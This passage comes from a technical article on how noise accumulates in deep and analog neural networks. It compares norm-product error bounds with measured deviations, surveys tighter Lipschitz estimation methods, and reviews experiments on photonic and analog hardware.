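| 20, 20, 20 | second hidden layer | 13.3 | 0.83 |
| 20, 20, 20 | third hidden layer | 17.0 | 1.06 |
| 350, 250, 200 | second hidden layer | 8.9 | 0.56 |
| 350, 250, 200 | third hidden layer | 5.1 | 0.32 |

Three of the five gains are below 1, and the other two are barely above 1 even if every neuron operates where its activation is steepest. The output weights are a separate case because they feed a softmax rather than a sigmoid, but noise from every hidden layer passes through them.

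In the largest network, at most 56% of the variance of noise added to the first hidden layer reaches the second, and by the formula, at most 18% reaches the third. Noise in the first layer still reduced accuracy more than the same amount added directly to the third, so growth of the average variance cannot explain the result in this network.

The direction of the noise may explain this result. Fresh noise spreads evenly over all directions, including many that hardly affect the output. Trained weights amplify the directions that distinguish one digit from another, so inherited noise may be smaller in total and still do more harm. The shift in the mean could also contribute, since these experiments use very strong noise. The experiments measured accuracy rather than the noise covariance, so they cannot separate the two effects.

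When additive noise entered before the sigmoid, the ranking of the layers changed, and the weight statistics no longer predicted it. Those statistics also depend on training. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) found in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* that networks trained with noise withstand it better, most clearly when the noise is additive and correlated.

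### Extra layers that only add noise

Networks of different depths also have different weights, so comparing them changes the amplification as well as the number of noise sources. Kosmella and colleagues avoided this problem in simulations of LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, by inserting extra layers with identity weights and identity activations at four points. These layers leave the noiseless output unchanged but add noise like any other layer.

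At each of these points, the variance of the added noise is proportional to the number of extra layers. If the extra layers contribute most of the noise, doubling their number should have the same effect as multiplying the standard deviation of each layer's noise by √2. The simulations with tanh and ReLU followed this trend, with accuracy falling as layers were added and the network needing quieter components to compensate. A version of LeNet with linear activations also lost accuracy, but less.

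## Why does the bound overstate the error?

Suppose the layers of the worked example are linear and the weights are independent normal random variables with variance 1/d. Each weight matrix has an operator norm of about 2, so the error bound is 102, but the root-mean-square deviation is only 0.32.

Four steps in the derivation can make the bound too large: adding the lengths of the noise vectors, using the operator norm of each weight matrix, multiplying these norms, and using the steepest slope of each activation. Adding lengths explains little of the excess here, since the mean-square recursion, which adds squares instead, only lowers the bound from 102 to 59. The other three steps can overstate the gain of the layers, although using the steepest slope makes no difference in a linear network.

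### How little noise falls in the worst direction

Every d × d matrix has d perpendicular input directions, and it scales a vector's component along each one by the corresponding singular value. Independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every neuron also has variance σ² along each of these directions, because rotating the axes doesn't change its distribution. On average, each direction therefore receives 1/d of the noise's squared length, or energy, including the direction that the matrix stretches most. In the worked example, a noise vector of length 0.1 typically has a component of only 0.01 along that direction.

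The bound uses the operator norm of the d × d weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any input, whereas the layer multiplies the root-mean-square length of isotropic Gaussian noise by ‖W‖_F/√d. The two factors are equal if all singular values are equal. If only one singular value is nonzero, the operator norm is √d times as large, or 10 times for 100 neurons. For a large random matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d, the operator norm is about 2 and ‖W‖_F/√d is about 1.

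Gaussian noise rarely points in the worst direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) bounds how far the share of a noise vector's energy in m given directions, out of d, strays from its average of m/d. For one direction out of 100, the share exceeds a tenth in only about one noise vector in 800.

### Why the norms rarely multiply

In the earlier two-layer example, each matrix halves the coordinate that the other doubles. Their product therefore has norm 1, but the product of their norms is 4. The two are equal only if the first layer's most-stretched output lies in the direction that the second layer stretches most.

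An activation between two layers could in principle align the output direction that the first matrix amplifies most with the input direction that the second amplifies most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated the largest possible overlap when both directions are random and the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1. The overlap of two unit vectors u and v is the sum of the products u_iv_i. It is largest when the slope is 1 where a product is positive and 0 elsewhere, which leaves only the positive terms. In a wide layer, these add up to 1/π, or about 0.32. If each matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest, every activation layer therefore lowers the true gain by a factor of at least about π. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the product of norms is at least about 100 times too large.

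The factor π applies to the worst combination of slopes, which may not occur for any input. If a typical input activates a random half of 100 ReLU neurons, the overlap is only about 0.07.

Gaussian random matrices need a different calculation, because many of their singular values are close to the largest. A vector that misses the most-stretched direction can still grow along others. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, derived the singular values for products of such matrices in wide networks. For L linear layers with weight variance 1/d, the largest squared singular value of the product is

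(L + 1)^{L+1}/L^L.

The largest squared singular value is 4 for one layer, so the layer's norm is 2. For the product of ten layers it is 28.5, so the product stretches no vector by more than a factor of 5.3, while the ten norms multiply to 1,024. In deep networks, the largest stretch factor grows only as the square root of depth. The average squared singular value stays at 1, so typical noise keeps its length.

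### Where the activation is less steep

The bound uses the steepest slope of the activation for every neuron, but many neurons operate where the curve is flatter. If the weighted sums of tanh neurons follow a standard normal distribution, the root-mean-square slope is 0.68 rather than the maximum of 1. Over the nine layers after the first, this difference alone makes the bound on the first layer's noise about 30 times too large.

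For a ReLU layer with He initialisation, the bound uses the operator norm of the full random weight matrix, which is 2.83. A typical input switches off half of the neurons, and the remaining half of the matrix has a norm of 2.41. This also reduces the mean-square gain for Gaussian noise from 2 to 1.

The Lipschitz constant also leaves out the sign of the slope. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product of norms holds for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1, so it ignores the fact that ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never slope downwards. Suppose a network feeds x and −x into two neurons and adds their outputs. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the bound on the gain is 2. With ReLU, only one neuron is active at a time, and the true gain is 1. If the activation were the absolute value, which slopes downwards for negative inputs,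 the output would be 2|x| and the gain would be 2. Any bound that uses only the norms and the Lipschitz constant is the same for both networks.

The network's steepest slopes may also occur only at inputs it never receives. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) therefore measures the gain on real data instead, which cover a small part of all possible inputs. This measurement better describes the network's usual behaviour but gives no guarantee for other inputs.

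### How much each step contributes

The table shows the effect of removing the four sources of excess one after another in the worked example, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above. It uses Pennington and colleagues' formulas for wide networks. The Gaussian ReLU network has weight variance 2/d, and the orthogonal network uses random orthogonal matrices multiplied by √2. All values are deviations at the output.

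| Calculation | Linear, Gaussian weights | ReLU, Gaussian weights | ReLU, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | 102 | 1,800 | 7.5 |
| Squares added instead of lengths | 59 | 1,240 | 3.2 |
| Typical slopes instead of the steepest | 59 | 306 | 3.2 |
| Norm of the product instead of the product of norms | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Average stretching instead of the largest | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

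All three networks have the same typical deviation, but their bounds differ by a factor of up to 240. With Gaussian weights, most of the excess comes from multiplying the norms, which accounts for a factor of about 50 in the linear network and almost 200 in the ReLU network. Orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally, so the bound is only 24 times the typical deviation. The remaining excess comes mostly from ReLU, which removes different directions at each layer.

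The corrections overlap, so their factors depend on the order of the rows. Adding squares reduces the linear network's bound by a factor of 1.7 when applied first, but would reduce it by a factor of 3.2 if applied last.

The overstatement hardly depends on width, but it grows quickly with depth. For the linear network with Gaussian weights, the bound is 14 times the typical deviation at 5 layers, 320 times at 10 and more than 230,000 times at 20.

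Trained weights have more structure than random ones, but the bound can still be much larger than the actual error. For AlexNet, Zou and colleagues computed bounds on the squared gain that were about a thousand times larger than the values they could reach numerically.

### When the bound is nearly exact

The norms do multiply if neighbouring layers are aligned, so that each layer's most-stretched output lies along the direction the next layer stretches most. This happens, for example, if W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} = W_ℓW_ℓᵀ, because the two layers then have the same nonzero singular values and the output directions of one are the input directions of the next. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) uses this condition, with a small additional term for the bias.

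The bound can overstate the error from independent noise even when the layers are aligned. Suppose the layers are linear and every weight in all ten layers is 0.02. Each matrix doubles a signal that all 100 neurons share and removes everything else, so it has rank one and operator norm 2. The bound is again 102. The actual deviation depends on how the noise is correlated, even though every noise vector has a root-mean-square length of 0.1.

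| Noise | Root-mean-square deviation |
|---|---|
| A separate value for each neuron | 5.9 |
| One value for each layer, shared by its neurons | 59 |
| One value shared by all neurons in all layers | 102 |

With independent noise, only a hundredth of each layer's noise energy lies in the direction that later layers amplify. This reduces the deviation tenfold once, not at every layer, so the bound stays near 17 times the deviation however deep the network is. Noise shared within a layer lies entirely in the amplified direction. If a slow fluctuation in a supply voltage also adds the same value to every layer, the magnitudes of the layers' contributions add directly and the deviation equals the bound. The same figures hold for ReLU as long as the signals are positive and the noise never switches a neuron off.

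The bound can also be close to the actual error for independent noise if no layer amplifies some directions more than others. Luo and colleagues describe an activation called GroupSort, which sorts the signals within small groups instead of setting some of them to zero. It only rearranges the coordinates, so it preserves the length of a small deviation unless the noise changes the order within a group. With GroupSort and orthogonal weights, the mean-square bound of 0.32 is nearly exact for the worked example.

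Whether training aligns the layers depends on the network. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that singular vectors in deep linear networks can align so that training changes only the singular values. The larger nonlinear networks in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) were not aligned at the start of training. Their most-stretched directions aligned weakly soon afterwards, but this alignment then faded. The clearest exception was a transformer's query and key matrices, which have no activation between them.

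### Random and chosen perturbations

An adversary who knows the weights can choose a perturbation in the direction that the whole network stretches most. In the ten-layer linear network with Gaussian weights, that perturbation grows 5.3-fold, while random input noise keeps its length on average. Even the 5.3-fold growth is far below the bound of 1,024 obtained by multiplying the layers' operator norms.

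The difference is larger for a decision between two classes, because the decision depends on a single direction. Suppose the boundary between the classes is flat and lies at distance r from the input. The adversary reaches it with a perturbation of length r, perpendicular to the boundary. A random perturbation of length R has a component of only about R/√d in that direction, so it needs a length of about r√d to reach the boundary.

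This estimate describes a typical random perturbation, but even a small chance of error may be unacceptable. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) studied a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, for which √d is 50, and allowed a 1% probability of failure. The classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times longer than the shortest harmful perturbation. The Gaussian approximation gives a factor of 50/2.33 ≈ 21, since a standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 with probability 1%.

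Fawzi and colleagues also considered an adversary who can perturb the input only along m independent random directions and their combinations. The shortest harmful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without this restriction, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the factor is 100 for one direction and 10 for 100 directions. Mostly random noise can therefore still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

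Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on LeNet and two larger VGG image classifiers. For m between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the measured lengths were on average 0 to 10% above the prediction. The theory requires the boundary between any two classes to be nearly flat, and their plots of two-dimensional slices were consistent with this.

Szegedy and colleagues chose perturbations that made their digit classifiers fail on every image, and also tested random noise of the same size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised the test errors of three small classifiers only from about 2% to between 2.2% and 2.6%.

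### When a deviation changes the decision

A classifier usually computes one score per class and picks the highest, so a deviation in the scores matters only if it changes which score is highest. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved that the top class stays the same if the deviation is smaller than 1/√2 times the gap between the two highest scores.

The √2 comes from the length of the shortest deviation that makes the top two scores equal. If the highest score is 3 and the next is 2, that deviation lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, so its length is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Any shorter deviation leaves the top class with the highest score. The scores are the values before a final softmax, which doesn't change their order.

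If the 100 outputs of the linear network with Gaussian weights are class scores, a deviation of 0.32 cannot change the predicted class when the gap between the top two scores exceeds 0.45. From the error bound of 102, we could guarantee the predicted class only for gaps above 145.

Even the smaller gap of 0.45 is larger than random noise usually requires, because the noise spreads over all 100 scores instead of concentrating on the top two. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.045. With a gap of 0.10, the probability that noise raises a given lower score above the top score is about 1%. The total risk is higher if many scores are close to the top.

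The guarantee also improves if we treat the last layer separately. When that layer is linear, a deviation of length e_{L−1} in its input changes the difference between scores i and j by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖e_{L−1}, where w_i and w_j are rows i and j of the weight matrix. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this inequality in their numerical tests. For the Gaussian matrix, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is about 1.4, compared with √2‖W_L‖ = 2.8 in the general condition, so the gap needed to withstand noise from earlier layers is half as large. In analog hardware, the gap must also cover the last layer's own noise, which can change the difference by at most √2 times the length of that noise vector.

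## How large is the overstatement in trained networks, and can it be reduced?

The factors calculated so far come from random weights. For a trained network, we can compute the product of the layers' norms and compare it with the largest amplification we can find in tests. This comparison usually covers input noise, which passes through every layer. Noise from later layers passes through fewer matrices, so its bound tends to overstate the amplification by less.

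The usual measure of sensitivity at one input is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The network acts on a very small deviation as this matrix would, so the Jacobian's operator norm is the largest amplification of such a deviation at that input. The maximum of this norm over all possible inputs is the network's true Lipschitz constant. Testing a limited set of inputs gives a lower bound on this constant, and the product of the layers' norms gives an upper bound.

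### Measured gaps

In 2018, Zou and colleagues compared the bound with measured ratios for the convolutional layers of two image classifiers. AlexNet's five layers have gains of 0.26, 6.8, 6.5, 13.4 and 16.1, which multiply to a bound of 2,510. GoogLeNet is deeper, with 21 such layers and a typical gain of about 4, and its bound is 9.67 × 10¹². For each of a million random pairs of photographs, they then divided the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two images. The largest ratio was 0.0073 for AlexNet and 0.048 for GoogLeNet, so the bounds are 340,000 times and 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger, respectively.

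These ratios exaggerate the gap for small noise, because two photographs lie far apart and the output changes fastest over very short distances. Zou and colleagues also computed AlexNet's Jacobian at 500 images. They deleted the rows and columns that ReLU and max pooling switch off, then multiplied the remaining matrices. The largest norm was 1.44, about 200 times the largest ratio from pairs, so the bound is still 1,700 times too large for these images.

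Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to larger networks. For ResNet50, a residual network trained on ImageNet photographs, the product of norms was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest Jacobian norm they found using 200,000 images. Before training, the product was already about 10²⁷.

Most of this gap probably comes from looseness in the bound, not from sensitive inputs that the tests missed. Khromov and Singh trained a classifier with only two inputs so that they could test it densely. The largest Jacobian norm was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points spread over the whole input range, while the product of norms was 389. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they blended the 1,000 most sensitive images with one another, and the norms rose by less than a factor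 of two. Such a search cannot rule out a much more sensitive input elsewhere, but to close a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, the Jacobian norm at that input would have to be larger than the measured norms by about that much.

Training also raises the real sensitivity. In Khromov and Singh's ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the largest Jacobian norm grew 63-fold during training at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. Noise predictions based on untrained weights can therefore be far too low.

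The most extreme bound is for a transformer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the norm of every weight matrix while training language models with 145 million parameters. They also removed layer normalisation and rescaled the attention. With limits strict enough to keep the network's Lipschitz bound below 10, the model predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model, they had to relax the limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

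Newhouse and colleagues suspect that this bound is loose because the largest activation over 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This evidence is indirect because a network with small activations can still be very sensitive. For example, a steep sigmoid never outputs more than 1 but can amplify a small deviation a thousandfold.

Even a loose bound can reflect a real difference between networks. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy, about 45%, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger adversarial perturbations.

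### Noise that fades on its way through

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time. The noise vector was 10% as long as the layer's clean input. The relative error (the deviation divided by the length of the clean signal) fell rapidly in the later layers.

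They attribute this to trained weights amplifying the signal more than the noise. A linear layer multiplies the length of the signal x by ‖Wx‖/‖x‖, which can be much larger than the factor ‖W‖_F/√d for independent noise. If the signal doubles in length while the noise keeps its length, a relative error of 10% becomes 5%. In VGG-19, training greatly widened the gap between the two factors, especially from the eighth layer on. Arora and colleagues also trained an AlexNet on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. In the layer they show, the gap was smaller than in an AlexNet trained on the correct labels.

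Analog hardware adds noise in every layer. Suppose each layer halves the relative error it receives, then adds an independent relative error of 10%. The squares of these errors add, so the total levels off at 10% × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ⋯) = 11.5%, and most of it comes from the last layer.

The relative error can fall even while the deviation itself grows, if the signal grows faster. The result is also weak evidence about accuracy. In the sigmoid networks of Maksimov and colleagues, noise in the first hidden layer did the most harm, although it had the most layers in which to fade. The two experiments are hard to compare, however, because Maksimov and colleagues added the same absolute amount of noise to each layer, whereas Arora and colleagues scaled the noise to the signal.

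### Tighter figures and what they cover

Several methods give tighter figures than the product of norms. These range from the loosest, which hold for every input, to the tightest, which hold for one input or for small noise. In the table, L is the depth and d is the width.

| Method | Where the result holds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm for the first matrix after each noise source | any fixed input, on average over independent noise | about the same as the product of norms |
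| Norm of the whole product | every input, but only in linear networks | L matrix multiplications |
| Semidefinite programming (LipSDP) | every input | grows as L⁴d⁴ |
| Layer-wise semidefinite methods | every input | grows as Ld⁴, or Ld³ for the fastest version |
| Local semidefinite methods | every input in a chosen region | grows linearly with L |
| First-order estimate | one input, small noise | one backward pass per output |
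| Simulation | one input, any noise model, with statistical error | one noisy run per sample |

The cheapest improvement changes only the first matrix that each layer's noise meets. The mean-square recursion multiplies the noise's root-mean-square length, σ√d, by the operator norm of the next weight matrix. For independent noise, we can use the exact result, σ‖W_{ℓ+1}‖_F. Let q_ℓ be the mean squared deviation just after the activation of layer ℓ, before the layer adds m_ℓ. If m_ℓ is the only noise, then q_1 = 0 and

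q_{ℓ+1} ≤ a_{ℓ+1}²(‖W_{ℓ+1}‖²q_ℓ + σ²‖W_{ℓ+1}‖_F²), with E[e_L²] = q_L + σ²d.

For the ten-layer linear network with Gaussian weights, this lowers the root-mean-square bound from 59 to 30. For the network whose weights all equal 0.02, it lowers the bound from 59 to 5.9, which is the exact deviation. If all neurons in a layer share one noise value, we must replace ‖W_{ℓ+1}‖_F with the length of the vector of row sums of W_{ℓ+1}, and the bound for the second network returns to 59.

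The direction of a deviation does not affect how much an untrained linear layer with random weights scales it on average. Altinses and Schwung (2026) prove in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* that the layer multiplies the deviation's mean squared length by the same factor even if the deviation affects only a few neurons.

Using the norm of the whole product removes a larger source of overstatement, lowering the bound on the gain of the ten Gaussian matrices from 1,024 to 5.3. But this norm is not a valid bound when there are activations between the matrices. In the earlier network that feeds x and −x into two neurons and adds their outputs, the product of the two weight matrices is zero, but the true gain with ReLU is 1.

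In other networks, ReLU reduces the gain. When Zou and colleagues removed ReLU from GoogLeNet, the largest ratio between image pairs rose from 0.048 to 1,100. The product of the weight matrices alone can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate a nonlinear network's gain.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that Luo and colleagues review, bounds the gain for all inputs using the fact that common activations have slopes between 0 and 1. If a neuron's weighted sum changes by Δu between two inputs, its output changes by an amount Δφ in the same direction and by no more than |Δu|, so Δφ(Δu − Δφ) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative multiplier and searches for the multipliers that together give the smallest provable bound on the output.

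The two-neuron network shows how such a proof works. Let t be the change in x, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. Then

t² − (p + q)² = (t − p + q)² + 2p(t − p) + 2q(−t − q).

The last two terms are the two neurons' inequalities, each multiplied by 2, so neither can be negative. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, so the output change p + q never exceeds t. This proves that the gain is at most 1, which is its exact value.

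For larger networks, finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, LipSDP gives the tightest bounds known to be computable in polynomial time, but doubling the depth multiplies the computation by 16. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) tested random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute time limit. LipSDP failed at 30 layers, and a simpler version with one multiplier per layer failed at 50.

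The successors of LipSDP solve one small problem per layer and pass a matrix summarising the earlier layers to the next. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) proved in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* that this split loses no tightness for fully connected networks if the multipliers are still chosen jointly. *ECLipsE* chooses them one layer at a time, looking only one layer ahead, so its bounds are slightly looser.

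Width remained a problem. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) found no earlier acceleration method that worked well for networks that were both deep and wide. The full version of ECLipsE took more than 30 minutes on a network with 50 layers of 300 neurons each. ECLipsE-Fast, which replaces each small optimisation with a formula, took 16 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons each.

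The ECLipsE-Fast formula gives up some accuracy. Its bound for the two-neuron network is √2 ≈ 1.41, while the exact value is 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* adds an adjustable factor c between 0 and 2, which equals 1 in ECLipsE-Fast. The bound then becomes √(2/c), which approaches the exact value as c approaches 2. The best c differs between networks, so a user has to search for it. On four three-layer classifiers of handwritten digits, the best of the new formulas lowered the bounds by 3 to 8%, for example from 18.8 to 17.3.

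To cover noise from every layer, we can apply any of these methods to layers 2 to L, then layers 3 to L, and so on, and use the results in place of the products of gains in the unrolled sum. But no bound on the gain that holds for every input and direction can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. In the linear network with Gaussian weights, even the exact constants give a deviation of 1.2, compared with a typical deviation of 0.32.

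### Bounds near one input

A local bound covers only the inputs within a chosen distance of one input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes such a bound layer by layer. At each layer, it first bounds how far each neuron's weighted sum can move while the input stays in the region. This gives a narrower range for the slope of the neuron's activation function, which is then used in the semidefinite problem for that layer.

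For example, suppose a tanh neuron has a weighted sum of 2 at the centre of the region, and the sum changes by at most 0.3 within it. Its slope then lies between 0.04 and 0.13 instead of between 0 and 1. In a ReLU network, a small enough region usually fixes every slope at 0 or 1, so the network is linear there. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, the bound approached the norm of the Jacobian as the region shrank.

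The method assumes that only the input changes, but analog noise also changes the signals inside the network. To cover noise added after layer ℓ, a designer would apply the method to the remaining layers, using a region around the clean signal h_ℓ large enough to contain the accumulated deviation. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

### The first-order estimate

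If the noise is small, we can drop the search for a worst case and calculate the typical deviation at one input. Let J_ℓ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to h_ℓ, the output of layer ℓ. To first order, the noise m_ℓ changes the network's output by J_ℓm_ℓ. The contributions of different layers are independent, so their mean squares add:

E[e_L²] ≈ σ²(‖J_1‖_F² + ‖J_2‖_F² + ⋯ + ‖J_L‖_F²), with J_L = I.

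This is the exact formula for linear networks, except that the activation slopes at one input replace the fixed factors. J_ℓ is the product of the later weight matrices, with each row scaled by the slope of its neuron.

Take three tanh layers without biases, each with the weight matrix used in earlier examples, whose rows are (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1). Every neuron adds noise of standard deviation 0.01 after its activation. For the input (1, 1), the calculation runs as follows:

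| Layer | Output without noise | Slopes of the two neurons | ‖J_ℓ‖_F² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.537, 0.947) | not needed | 0.149 |
| 2 | (0.312, 0.880) | 0.903 and 0.225 | 0.528 |
| 3 | (0.185, 0.811) | 0.966 and 0.343 | 2 |

The first row of J_2, for example, is 0.966 × (0.6, 0) = (0.580, 0), and the second is 0.343 × (0.8, 1) = (0.274, 0.343). Their squared entries sum to 0.528. The three values in the last column sum to 2.68, so the root-mean-square deviation is about 0.01 × √2.68 = 0.016.

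For the input (0, 0), every slope is 1 and the sum is 6.77, as in the linear network with these weights. The next table compares both estimates with the bounds.

| Calculation | Deviation | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound, adding lengths | 0.059 | all inputs at once |
| Mean-square bound | 0.035 | any fixed input |
| Mean-square bound with the Frobenius norm | 0.028 | any fixed input |
| First-order estimate at (0, 0) | 0.026 | that input, small noise |
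| First-order estimate at (1, 1) | 0.016 | that input, small noise |

The first-order estimate is largest at (0, 0), because none of the weights is negative and all the slopes are at their maximum there. The Frobenius version of the bound is only 6% above this value, so it can hardly be tightened for this small network. The deviation is lower at (1, 1) because some neurons are partly saturated there, which a bound that must hold for every input cannot take into account.

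The estimate can be too low or too high. When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is below zero by half the standard deviation of the noise, its slope is 0, so the estimate predicts no noise at its output, but the actual root-mean-square deviation is 0.46 times the standard deviation of the noise. In the twelve-layer network of Semenova and colleagues, the estimate is too high for an input at the midpoint because it keeps growing after saturation has stopped the actual noise from growing.

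The amount of computation depends on the number of outputs. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to every layer, so a classifier with ten classes needs ten passes per input. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Khromov and Singh calculated that computing the Jacobians for all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training ResNet50. An approximate method takes less computation: multiply each output by +1 or −1 at random, add the results and run one backward pass. The squared length of the gradient at layer ℓ, averaged over the random signs, equals ‖J_ℓ‖_F², so averaging a few repetitions gives an estimate.

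### Simulation

The most direct method is to run the noisy network many times on one input, measure the output deviation each time, and average the squares. This average captures the effects of saturation, the kinks of ReLU and any shift in the mean. It can also capture the effects of correlated noise, clamping or signal-dependent noise, if the designer can model them.

The statistical error is usually small. In the worked example with orthogonal weights, the squared deviation varies between runs by about 14% of its mean. With 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the root-mean-square deviation is about 0.315 to 0.318. If a network's noise is concentrated in a few output directions, the deviation varies more, so the same precision requires more runs.

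Rare large deviations are harder to measure. If none of N independent runs exceeds a limit, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of exceeding it is below about 3/N. A thousand such runs can therefore show that the probability is below about 0.3%, but showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs.

The same rule applies to inputs. If a designer tests 1,000 randomly chosen images and the root-mean-square deviation stays below the limit on all of them, then with 95% confidence it exceeds the limit on fewer than 0.3% of images from the same source. The test doesn't cover images from a different source or inputs chosen to make the noise as harmful as possible, so for those the designer still needs a bound that holds for every input.

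## What has been measured on analog and optical hardware?

A direct hardware test of the growth laws would measure the output deviation after every analog layer in networks of several depths. Most published experiments report classification accuracy instead. Accuracy shows whether a network tolerated its noise, but networks with very different deviations can be equally accurate. The experiments also differ in how many layers the signal crosses before a converter digitizes it, and in how much of the error is random noise rather than fixed device error.

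### Analog layers in a row

In most optical processors, the signal crosses only one layer before it is digitised. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built one that fits in a standard equipment rack. Its optical core has nine inputs and three outputs. A computer splits each layer of the network into pieces of that size, adds up the digitised results and applies the activation. They used a three-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

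*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger processor from the company Lightmatter. According to Physics World, the processor has four photonic cores of 128 × 128 elements and runs the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. It uses a 16-bit digital format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor, so here too the analog part covers one matrix product at a time. The noise in that part can't be inferred from the format. For comparison, the chip in *LightIN* multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with a precision of 6.22 bits. If this means that the signal range is 2^6.22 times the standard deviation of the noise, then that standard deviation is about 1.3% of the range.

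*Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that uses so little light that each hidden neuron's detector registers either a click or nothing. A camera turns the clicks into electronic signals before the second and last layer.

*Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip with three consecutive analog layers. Six beams pass through three meshes of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. After each of the first two meshes, an activation unit diverts part of each beam to a photodiode. The photodiode's current shifts the resonance of a microring, which changes how much of the remaining light gets through. The chip has no amplifiers between layers and does not digitise the signal before the output.

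*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that sends the signal around a loop. Sixteen microLEDs encode the signal, a light modulator applies the weights, and analog electronics apply tanh and feed the result back to the microLEDs. The signal settles after about nine passes, all with the same weights, and the machine reads it out digitally only after it has settled.

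Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025), in *Fully analog end-to-end online training*, trained a single layer with two weights on their chip, but only simulated a deeper network with 210 weights.

The table compares the main experiments. The entry for Lightmatter's processor relies on heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*.

| Experiment | Analog layers in a row | Noise or precision | Result on hardware | Digital comparison |
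|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, MNIST | 1 of 3 | 10.9% error per matrix product | 98.1% correct | close |
| Meyer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 5 | 10.9% error per matrix product | 72.0% correct | clearly better |
| Ahmed and colleagues, BERT and ResNet | 1 | 16-bit number format | runs both models | comparable |
| Ma and colleagues, MNIST | 1 of 2 | signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 in the hidden layer | 98.0% correct | similar in simulation |
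| Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, spoken vowels | 3 of 3 | matrix fidelity of 0.987 | 92.7% correct | 92.7% correct |
| Kalinin and colleagues, digits and clothing | about 9 passes | 9-bit weights | labels for the full test sets | same label for 99.8% of images |

Some of the test sets were small. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used 294 vowel recordings, and Meyer and colleagues used 400 photographs, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 and ±4 percentage points. Ma and colleagues used 100 images and ran each one 30 times. The repeats measure the effect of the random clicks but don't reduce the uncertainty from using so few images.

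Most of the network in Kalinin and colleagues' machine is digital. A digital layer with 12,544 weights first reduces each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers, and the analog loop has 256 weights. The loop still contributes, since a linear classifier with the same number of parameters was less accurate.

### What conversion to digital does to noise

A converter stores a signal's value with the noise already on it, and the next layer takes that noisy value as its input. The noisy-layer equation therefore applies to the five-layer network of Meyer and colleagues even though each layer ends in a converter.

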